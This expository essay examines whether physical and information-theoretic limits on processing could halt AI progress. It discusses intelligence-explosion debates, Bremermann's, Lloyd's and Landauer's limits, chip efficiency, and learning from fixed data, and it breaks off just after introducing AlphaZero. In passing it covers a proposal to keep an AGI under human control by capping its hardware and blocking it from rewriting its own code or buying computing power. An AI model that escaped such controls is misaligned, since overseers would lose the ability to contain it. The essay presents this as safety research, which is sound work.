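# Hardware limits on the input a machine can process, and whether they bound AI capability

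## The argument and the terms it uses

Hardware limits how fast a computer can take in data, how much it can store, and how much it can process in a given time. Some writers argue that these limits on input also limit what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, and that AI progress must therefore end, perhaps soon.

The argument comes up mostly in debates about recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones again. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a process would bring an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Sceptics reply that it would run into the limits of hardware first. Eric Holloway, in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, names processing throughput as the bottleneck, and Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, appeals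 to the physical side of computing. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Finite hardware can take in, hold and process only a finite amount of data.
2. What a system can do depends on how much input it processes.
3. Present machines are near the limit on what they can process.

So AI capability will soon stop rising.

Nobody disputes the premise that finite hardware handles only finite data, so the dispute is over the other two premises. Physicists have calculated ultimate limits, such as Bremermann's limit on how fast a given mass can process information. People who take an intelligence explosion seriously also accept that there are limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works through equations in which capability goes to infinity, but says he is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He lists several points where growth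 might level off, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and the information missing from the training data. Walsh (2016), writing on the sceptical side in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, also holds that physical laws will limit any thinking machine.

On a weak reading, the claim that capability depends on input means that a system needs some input to do anything at all. That is true, but it doesn't show that limiting the amount of input limits capability. The argument needs a stronger reading, on which capability rises with the amount of input and stops rising when the amount does. Recent history gives this stronger reading some support. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a review of the scientific evidence, attributes recent advances to more computing power, better algorithms,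 and larger and better datasets. Computing power and dataset size are quantities, whereas better algorithms get more out of the same input.

Some sceptics about runaway self-improvement have given examples that count against the stronger reading. Walsh doubts that speed alone brings intelligence and, adapting an image from the writer Vernor Vinge, says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. A forum post, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, imagines an AI trained only on pictures of trees, which would make no progress in quantum physics even with a hundred times today's computing power. In both cases the system is limited by what it learns from or how it learns, and more throughput would not change that. Under some definitions of intelligence, a system could also become more intelligent while its input stayed fixed. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, for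 whom intelligence is closer to capability per unit of input than to capability itself. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calls one system more intelligent than another if it picks out more correct hypotheses with the same accessible knowledge and computing budget.

The claim that machines are near their limit holds only if later hardware cannot raise that limit by much, because a system that makes full use of today's chips will improve when the chips do. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that energy efficiency could improve about a hundredfold with the current type of chip and about a millionfold with chips close to the physical limit. Running more chips on energy captured on Earth would add another factor of about a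 hundred thousand. These estimates are rough and set human constraints aside, and Forethought grants that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit. The estimates therefore count against the claim, but they do not guarantee that progress will continue.

### How a language model handles its input

Much of the evidence comes from large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text somewhat shorter on average than an English word. A model may break "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able", to use an example from USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one request. If a document is longer than the window, the user has to shorten it, split it, or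 have another program select the relevant parts.

Most current language models are transformers, which rely on a step called attention. In this step the model compares each token with earlier ones and draws information from them, which is how a pronoun can take its meaning from a name several pages before. The model writes one token at a time and repeats this step over the text so far for each new token. To avoid recomputing everything about the earlier tokens each time, the system stores and reuses a record of them, called the key-value cache. In a standard transformer this cache grows with every token the model reads or writes.

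The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built to do the calculations of AI models in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Designers give more of an accelerator's silicon to arithmetic, and less to control, than they do in an ordinary processor. According to John Hennessy's lecture slides at Stanford, arithmetic units take up 39% of Google's second TPU and 21% of a Skylake processor core, while control circuits take up 2% of the TPU and 30% of the Skylake core. Memory takes up 44% of the TPU, more than arithmetic does.

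Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations; one multiplication of two numbers is one FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model on users' requests. Poleg, in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, compares training to schooling and says that pretraining, the long first stage, uses most of the FLOP. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an international review summarised by Inside Privacy. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of that. If Forethought's estimate is even roughly right, present models could get much more out of the arithmetic used to train them.

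### Three kinds of input

In the argument, "input" covers three quantities: all the data a system is trained on, the data it holds during one task, and the data that arrive from its sensors each second. A different property of the hardware limits each one.

For training data, that property is the arithmetic rate, the number of FLOP that the hardware performs per second. Every token of training text requires some arithmetic, so a faster machine processes more text in a given time. Neither the training time nor the number of machines is fixed, so the limit depends partly on how much time and money a developer is willing to spend. A single chip that performed 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 3,200 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, while 13,000 such chips, kept fully busy, would need about three months. In his slides, Hennessy recommends using more chips and training for longer when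 models' needs grow faster than the hardware.

A shortage of text worth training on is a separate problem from hardware limits, because faster chips would not increase the supply of text. The USCC glossary uses the term "data wall" for the point at which models stop improving much because developers have largely used up the available data. A developer could reach that point with hardware capacity to spare. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* bases its argument on the shortage of data.

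During a single task, memory size limits how much input a model can process, whether that input is a contract, a long conversation, or the files of a software project. The accelerators' memory has to hold both the model and the key-value cache, which grows with the input, so a longer input leaves less room for anything else, including other users' requests. A model can have learned from far more text during training than it could ever hold in memory at once.

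Processing sensor data depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. Limited bandwidth is the biggest problem for what the USCC glossary calls embodied AI, machines that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and surgical robots. A training run can finish late on slow hardware, but a self-driving car has to process sensor data in time to respond to the road. Chipmakers developed high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips close to the processor, to reduce the time processors spend waiting for data.

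However, a machine need not keep everything its sensors deliver. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, say a single human glance can contain up to 576 Mb of data, but note that an image of 75 by 50 pixels is enough to identify George W. Bush. A system could discard nearly all the data in the glance early and still perform that task just as well.

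Pairing inputs with hardware properties is a simplification. For example, memory bandwidth also affects how fast a language model generates text, because the chip has to read the key-value cache for each new token. But the three quantities can change independently. A developer can enlarge a context window without adding training data, and a car's computer may drop half its video frames while language models train on more text than ever.

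### When a limit binds

Any machine has many limits, and most of them make no difference to what it does. A limit is *binding* if relaxing it, with all else unchanged, would make the system more capable. For example, a car with a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour might be in slow town traffic. Raising its top speed would not get the driver home any sooner, but clearing the road would. On a racetrack, the same top speed might be the only binding limit.

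*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a limit on the size of training runs. Many training steps have to run one after another, each takes some minimum time, and processing more tokens per step brings diminishing returns beyond a certain point. Epoch AI estimates that these delays would cap training runs on modern GPU systems at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the cap is 30,000 to a million times that figure, so raising it would not have improved any model at that scale.

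*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that power, cooling, networking or data centres could fall short well before fundamental limits on computing become relevant. The paper compares the compute that the available infrastructure can support with the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement is larger, developers cannot deploy the capability even if they have the software for it. Algorithmic progress can reduce the requirement, so a limit that binds one year may stop binding the next, even if no chips are added.

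*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a related question from economics, which is whether compute and cognitive labour are "gross complements", meaning roughly that a shortage of one holds back output however plentiful the other becomes. Sceptics about self-improvement think they are, because researchers, human or artificial, eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a great deal of compute. If cognitive labour can substitute for enough of that compute, a fixed stock of chips is much less of an obstacle.

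### Restricting hardware on purpose

If hardware limits capability, a builder could set the limit deliberately. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed this as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human abilities. They would give an AGI resources no greater than a person's, so that its abilities stay near human level and people keep control of it.

They recommend far less than 10 gigabytes of storage, and regard more than about 10 as unsafe because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12. Working memory would hold two or three pointers to stored items, to imitate how few things a person can keep in mind. The system would retrieve data more slowly than people do, and would take longer to decide when the options were more uncertain. It would perform fewer operations per second than the human brain, for which they cite an upper estimate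 of 10^17.

This plan assumes that capability follows the amount of processing. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise that evolution may not have given the brain the best possible algorithms, so a machine limited to the brain's rate of operations could still outperform it. They call hardware limits alone "insufficient" and add software restrictions, including measures to stop the system from rewriting its own code or buying computing power online. They also concede that a machine under such heavy constraints might never reach general intelligence. The storage limit looks loose today, since Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, which the USCC glossary lists as a small language model, has 3.8 billion learned values, which fit into less than 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. The human benchmarks are also uncertain. Estimates of the brain's storage run from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and in *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi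 and Yampolskiy (2020) later called for standardised data on human limits.

Luuk would instead restrict what a system may do and what it may know. The case rests partly on simulations of agents that make progress by testing hypotheses, where each test takes a fixed time however intelligent the agent is. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were quick. The fixed testing time is an assumption of the model, so the result illustrates the argument more than it confirms it. Luuk also accepts that the protection weakens in purely digital work, where a system can run its tests quickly.

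## What physics allows a machine to process and store

A machine of finite mass has finite energy, and quantum mechanics limits how fast a given amount of energy can carry or change information. Physicists can use these two facts to estimate the most that any machine of a given mass could process, whatever its design. The mathematician Hans Bremermann published an early such estimate in 1962.

### Bremermann's limit

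Bremermann started from the point that a machine can act on information only if something physical represents it, such as a hole in a paper tape or a magnetised spot. He took energy levels as the general case and reasoned as follows:

1. A mass m contains the energy mc², where c is the speed of light. For one gram this is about 9 × 10^13 joules, and a machine cannot use more than that to represent information.
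2. A machine has to tell two energy levels apart before they can stand for different values. Bremermann read Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as saying that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time Δt, where ΔE × Δt is at least Planck's constant h, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.
3. In a measurement lasting one second, the smallest usable packet of energy is therefore 6.6 × 10^-34 joules. The machine does best if it divides all its energy into packets of that size and lets each represent one bit. Shorter measurements need proportionally larger packets, so the number of bits per second stays the same.
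4. The maximum rate is then mc²/h. For one gram this comes to about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second, which Bremermann rounded up to 2 × 10^47.

He used "processing" to mean sending bits over channels inside the machine, such as between the memory and the arithmetic unit, and he counted the traffic on all the channels together. His figure therefore limits throughput, not how much a machine can store or how much it can achieve with each bit. He called the result a conjecture and admitted that his argument did not address every complication. Some colleagues found it too imprecise, but he thought its value lay in its generality, since it covered serial computers, parallel computers and living things.

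Bremermann then applied the limit to problems that a computer might try to solve by checking every possibility. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the limit for ten billion years, would process about 4 × 10^92 bits. Chess has some 10^120 possible sequences of moves. A 100-by-100 grid of black or white cells, which is coarser than a 1960s television picture, has 2^10,000 possible patterns, or about 10^3,000. Even at one bit per possibility, the computer could check only a negligible fraction of the chess sequences or the grid patterns.

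Faster hardware hardly helps with such a search, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A problem with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n possible answers. At one bit per answer, the Earth-sized computer could check them all for about 307 variables, and a second Earth would raise that to 308. Bremermann wrote that, for problems of principle, the computers of 1962 were about as fast as computers would ever be. He was right in the sense that a trillionfold increase in speed adds only about 40 variables to an exhaustive search.

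Bremermann expected faster computers to help greatly, but thought that progress on pattern recognition and theorem proving had to come from better methods, especially ones that discard unpromising possibilities early. His own attempts at such a method, which simulated evolution, kept getting stuck short of the best solution. Other methods worked. Although Bremermann's limit rules out perfect chess by brute force, chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. Image-recognition systems also handle pictures much larger than 100 by 100 without listing the patterns they might contain.

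### Later bounds on speed and storage

Physicists have since objected to the second step of the derivation. A review, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), describes Bremermann's treatment as largely disputed. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains the mistake: the uncertainty principle sets a minimum time for a system to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it, not a minimum time for measuring an energy.

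Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a related theorem that Lloyd relies on. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least time h/4E to reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting state. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. The overlap between the system's starting state and its state at time t begins at 1 and must reach 0 for the two to be fully distinguishable. An elementary inequality for cosines shows that the overlap cannot reach 0 before time h/4E.

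If each logical operation requires such a change of state, a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to an imaginary one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that devotes all its mass-energy to computing, and obtained 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Per gram, that is four times Bremermann's figure before rounding. Lloyd counts logical operations rather than transmitted bits, as Bremermann does, but his sounder derivation gives a number of similar size. Parallel processing does not raise the total, because dividing the energy among more logic gates makes each gate slower.

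Lloyd's figure also assumes that a machine completes its operations one distinguishable state at a time, which later work has challenged. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum system that carries out any number of operations while passing through only a few fully distinguishable states. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked so that the operations stay in order. The whole computation takes about the minimum time the theorem allows for flipping a single bit. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a limit also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can pack information or how fast it can transmit it. His design uses at least one additional quantum bit for each step, so a limit on density would prevent it from running for an unlimited number of steps in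 a fixed space. Lloyd's number is thus a reasonable estimate for machines that fit his assumption, not a theorem about every possible computer.

Physics also limits how much a machine can store. A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, and entropy is a measure of the number of states. Jacob Bekenstein used black hole physics to derive an upper limit on the entropy of any object of a given size and energy. In bits, the Bekenstein bound is 2πRE/(ħc ln 2), where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is its total energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The bound for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

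Present hardware is nowhere near either limit. NVIDIA's 2025 carbon footprint summary for its HGX B200 board lists a weight of 32 kilograms, up to 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a peak of 1.44 × 10^17 FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers. That peak assumes the chips can skip some of the arithmetic. Per kilogram, the board performs about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which is 35 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. A FLOP involves many elementary operations, but even if each one counts as 10,000, a gap of 31 orders of magnitude remains. The board stores about 3.5 × 10^11 bits per kilogram, roughly 30 orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound for the one-litre sphere.

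Most of the speed gap comes from two features of ordinary computers that Lloyd points out. Nearly all of a computer's energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. An ordinary computer also uses a huge number of electrons to represent each bit, which makes the machine reliable and easier to manufacture. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach the ultimate limits, and a machine that turned its whole mass into computing energy would have little in common with a GPU.

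### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Engineers have to deal with heat long before they run out of mass-energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Erasing information produces heat because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, as Reilly and Lloyd (2025) explain in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the inputs cannot be recovered from the output alone. Reversible laws do not allow that information to be destroyed, so it has to pass into the surroundings, where it appears as heat.

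A gate can avoid this energy loss if it retains enough information to reconstruct its inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett worked out how a whole computer could run on reversible steps. But real machines make errors, and a computer that corrects them has to erase the record of each error or keep finding room to store it. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that the resources this takes grow in proportion to the length of the computation, however low the error rate. Reversible computing could therefore get below Landauer's minimum per operation, but long computations would still need resources to correct errors.

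Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a 5-nanometre transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. The H100, an NVIDIA GPU, uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit FLOP, which is 250 million times the minimum. The second comparison is misleading because a FLOP involves much more than erasing one bit. Multiplying two numbers takes many gates, and the chip also has to move data between them. Longer numbers take more energy to multiply. In the simplest multiplication circuit, the number of gates grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as many gates as a 4-bit one.

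Comparing a chip with Landauer's limit requires an estimate of how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought reasons that an 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which loses 8 bits, and rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Landauer's limit then allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, compared with about 10^13 today, which is the basis for Forethought's estimate of a millionfold improvement. The calculation assumes an almost ideal device, in which erasing each lost bit uses the minimum possible energy and nothing else uses any.

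### How much further conventional chips can improve

Almost all processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), whose limits are much closer. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates these limits by adding up the energy that transistors and wires use in one 4-bit FLOP.

The estimate for transistors multiplies the energy of one switch by the number of switches per FLOP. A transistor running at Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, so the estimate allows 10 to 100 times as much energy and uses a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. The number of switches is based on an actual circuit design. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch at any time, so the lowest figure is 30 switches per FLOP. Control circuits and other overheads could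 raise it to 3,000.

Each signal also has to charge a wire. The energy this takes is the product of the wire's capacitance per unit length (how much charge it takes up for a given voltage), its length, the number of wires, and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors shorten the wires, but capacitance per unit length has barely changed in one or two decades. The voltage cannot fall very far either, because transistors need a clear difference between on and off. Ho and colleagues consider values from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 in current chips.

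A simulation that repeatedly drew values from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. This is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, after adjusting for the length of the numbers. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues' estimate is generous in one respect, because it counts the wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the longer ones that lead to memory. By their figures, reading one bit from memory takes about 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit FLOP. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) identifies connections within and between chips as the main source of energy overhead, and some writers argue that the burden of moving data will end progress.

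The estimate also covers only one technology. It leaves out reversible logic, analogue circuits, optical connections, and chips that compute inside their memory. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that conventional chips are approaching the CMOS limit and that further gains will require new devices and materials. According to the review, the energy per operation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s. A further two orders would be small by comparison, which gives some support to the view that conventional chips can't improve much more.

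Newer work has not replaced the estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses it and warns that other bottlenecks might take effect first. Newer hardware is also still well below the limit. NVIDIA gives a rate of 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit FLOP per second for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The central estimate of the limit is more than 300 times higher. The H100 calculation covers only the chip's own power and converts a 16-bit rate into a 4-bit one, so comparing the two figures does not show that Rubin is less efficient.

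*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the energy efficiency of the leading machines rose 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, mostly because operators installed newer chips. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 18 years. It could take longer, because progress may slow as chips get closer to the limit.

Even at the limit, developers could still add chips and electricity, but they could no longer count on getting more computing from each joule. Whether this would hold them back depends on cost. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at 2023 prices, while the chip itself cost about $30,000. At those prices, energy efficiency had only a modest effect on the cost of computing. It would matter more if chips became much cheaper and electricity did not.

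### Whether intelligence would meet these limits

Walsh expects physical laws to limit any thinking machine, but in 2016 he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubts that intelligence will then grow exponentially, partly because of fundamental limits. He expects the physical limits to be much less restrictive for electronic or quantum machines than for brains, but others might emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in human social groups, derived from an observed correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to such a limit, but little reason to think that the limit must be far above it.

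In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies by presenting Walsh's arguments alongside his own earlier work, which cites Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd for limits that no future hardware will overcome. He agrees that intelligence has physical and theoretical limits, but argues that they may be too distant to reach in practice, in which case an intelligence explosion would look the same with or without them. He also speculates that physical constants might change over time, but his argument does not depend on this.

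The figures support Yampolskiy on the physical limits. Neither Bremermann's limit nor Lloyd's binds any present system. If operations per kilogram doubled every two years from the level of the B200 board, they would take about 230 years to reach Lloyd's figure. His limit does show that exponential growth in computing per kilogram could not continue for a thousand years, and that no machine will ever play chess by listing every game. But it can't show that progress will slow in the next ten or twenty years, because a machine a million times faster than today's would still be far below it.

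Reilly and Lloyd also hold that current AI is not close to physical limits. They compare the megawatts used to train a large language model with the 20 watts a brain uses, and attribute the difference to the design of digital systems. The comparison is loose, because it sets training a model against running a brain, and the two do not perform equally well at the same tasks. Still, if the brain does roughly similar work on 20 watts, physics does not require machines to use as much power as they do today.

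Walsh also suggests that complexity itself may limit intelligence. Yampolskiy's point about distance does not rule this out, since nobody has calculated where such a limit would lie. But Walsh supports the suggestion only with a weak analogy to Dunbar's number. That number comes from a correlation with brain size, so it suggests that a larger brain could manage a larger group.

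## Whether a machine can learn more without more data

Some sceptics about AI argue from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. Their case does not depend on mass or energy, so the long distance between present chips and the physical limits does not answer it. Eric Holloway made such an argument in 2019 in Mind Matters, in reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to improve itself indefinitely. It has five steps:

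1. AI has advanced mainly because of faster processors and larger datasets. Its basic techniques are decades old. Backpropagation, the method that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, comes from the control theory of the 1960s.
2. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot increase the information it holds about anything. AI is a form of processing, so it cannot add information either.
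3. More information therefore requires more data.
4. Even with an unlimited supply of data, a machine can use only as much as it can process, so the bottleneck is processing throughput.
5. Throughput has grown because of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Transistors cannot shrink forever. When processors stop improving, AI will stop too, or improve so slowly that further investment is not worthwhile.

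Holloway called the end point "peak AI" and thought it might come soon. He quoted a 2016 news report in which Intel suggested that silicon transistors could shrink for only another five years.

### The data processing inequality

The theorem in the second step is correct. It uses Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to record the value of X, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

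Suppose that X is some fact about the world, Y is data that depend on X, and Z is anything a machine produces from Y without further access to X. Information theorists write this as a chain, X → Y → Z. The inequality is then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof counts what Y and Z together reveal about X in two different orders:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The machine made Z from Y alone, so someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. So I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

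*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a man who says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. Even the most brilliant listener cannot work out the sex of the third, because the statement contains no information about it. A family photograph would help by providing new data.

The inequality therefore means that no conclusion can contain more information about the world than the data behind it. This applies to every algorithm, even on a computer of unlimited power. But the inequality sets only an upper limit, and a given system may be well below it. If a set of medical scans contains enough information to identify 95% of tumours and today's program finds 70%, a better program could find more in the same scans.

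Holloway's third step would follow only if AI systems already extracted everything relevant from their data, which he does not show. The fourth step has a separate problem, because throughput and information are different quantities. A machine that reads a million copies of one book processes far more data than if it read one copy, but it gains no more information. If the supply of data were unlimited, developers could choose more informative data and teach a system more at the same processing rate.

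### Answers already in the data

Shannon's measure also treats everything that follows from the data as already known. The 13-bit number 8,051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97, and of no other pair of primes. The number determines its factors, so their entropy given the number is zero, and a computer that finds them adds no information in Shannon's sense.

Finding them still takes work. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83. A quicker method needs no extra data or faster machine. It starts by noticing that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². That equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which gives both factors at once.

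With larger numbers, the work can become impossible in practice. A 2,048-bit number fits in 256 bytes, about as much as a few lines of text. If it is the product of two primes of equal length, there are around 10^305 primes to try, far too many even for Bremermann's Earth-sized computer. Mathematicians know far better methods, but none that would let a known classical (non-quantum) machine factor a well-chosen number of this size, and some widely used encryption relies on this.

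Factoring supports Holloway in one respect, because it shows that processing can be a binding limit. However, the limit here is on computing steps, not data. A better algorithm can sometimes save most of those steps, as the example of 8,051 shows.

### Information for a machine with limited computing power

Shannon's theory assumes an observer who can compute anything. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure without that assumption, in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. They start with a family V of predictive models, for instance all those that run within a certain time. H_V(X) is the lowest average surprise that any model in the family can achieve when it predicts X, with surprise measured as the logarithm of 1 over the probability the model gave to the true value. The usable information that Y provides about X is the reduction in that surprise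 when the models can see Y:

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y).

If V contains every possible model, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only models that cannot factor large numbers, a 2,048-bit product gives them almost no usable information about its factors. A computer that factored the product and wrote down the answer would give those models complete information about the factors. Processing can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it.

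Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, see two gaps in this measure. It limits the time a model takes to run but not the time needed to find the model, and it measures only how unpredictable the data remain. Their own measure, *epiplexity* (from "epistemic complexity"), is the amount of structure a learner could take from the data.

Their definition considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples like them, within a time limit T. It selects the program P* that minimises

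|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the program P*, the first term is the data's epiplexity, S_T(X), and the second is the data's time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that assigns equal odds to every outcome does as well as any other. The sequence 010101... has little entropy and little epiplexity.

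Both quantities depend on the observer's computing power. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a generator turns 256 random bits into a million, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits for an efficient observer. The deterministic program has created information, in the sense of unpredictability, although nobody could learn anything useful from the output. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

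They prove a weaker theorem about structure, that for some kinds of data, epiplexity grows at least with the logarithm of the data's length. This minimum is much slower than the growth they see in natural data, so the case that computation can create useful structure depends mainly on their experiments.

### Experiments with simple rules and chess games

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train transformers and track their prediction error. The error never falls on random data, falls at once and stays low on very simple data, and keeps falling for a long time on data with a lot of structure, as the model learns one pattern after another. Adding up the error above its final level over the course of training gives a rough estimate of how much the model has learned. For more rigorous estimates, they train a second model on data generated by the first and count the bits needed to guide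 its training.

One experiment used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained models with one to nine layers to predict the last row from the first. They estimated the information in a test set of 100 million tokens.

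Under all three rules, the first row fully determines the last, so the Shannon entropy of the answer is zero. The rules are also equally short programs, and each ran for the same number of steps. Yet the models learned very different amounts from the data. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models soon predicted perfectly, so they had little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training and learned a lot of structure.

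A further experiment applied rule 30 for four steps to a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the input cells hidden. Hiding h cells made h bits of uncertainty unavoidable, and the models' error settled at h bits. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the models were testing all 2^h possible values of the hidden cells. The estimated epiplexity also grew, although hiding a few cells hardly lengthens the program that generates the data.

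Models that learn more structure do not always predict better. In a test with 64 steps of rule 54, some models predicted the last row directly, while others worked through the intermediate states four steps at a time. With little computing power, the direct models did better, probably by learning shortcuts such as which moving patterns appear and what happens when they collide. Above a certain computing budget, the step-by-step models abruptly overtook them and epiplexity dropped, because a machine with enough computing power can run the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data.

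The chess experiment bears most directly on Holloway's claim because it kept the same set of games throughout. Finzi and colleagues trained models of up to 160 million learned values on records of online games. One version of the records gave the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the position first. The order doesn't change the total Shannon information. But working out a position from the moves is straightforward, whereas a model that sees the position first has to infer how the players got there.

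At larger computing budgets, the data were harder to predict for the models that saw the position first, and those models learned more structure from them. Finzi and colleagues then gave a 10-million-parameter model of each kind 50,000 examples of two new tasks. Both did equally well on chess puzzles, but the one that saw the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This is a single comparison of small models, and they stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. Still, a model learned more from the same games when the data within them was ordered differently, which Holloway's third step does not allow for.

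The amount of raw data is also a poor guide to what a model can learn from it. Finzi and colleagues compared equal numbers of tokens of web text, chess games and small images. The text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail in the exact pixels.

Finzi and colleagues do find a limit to what a fixed dataset can teach. Using scaling laws, which are formulas for how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow, they calculate that the amount of structure a model can extract levels off as computing power increases. After that, only a larger dataset raises it. This limit is a milder version of Holloway's third step, and it applies to a model that learns by predicting a given dataset, not to one that can generate its own experience.

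### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a system that DeepMind described in 2018, generated its own experience by playing against itself. Given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games to study, it reached a superhuman level in all three.

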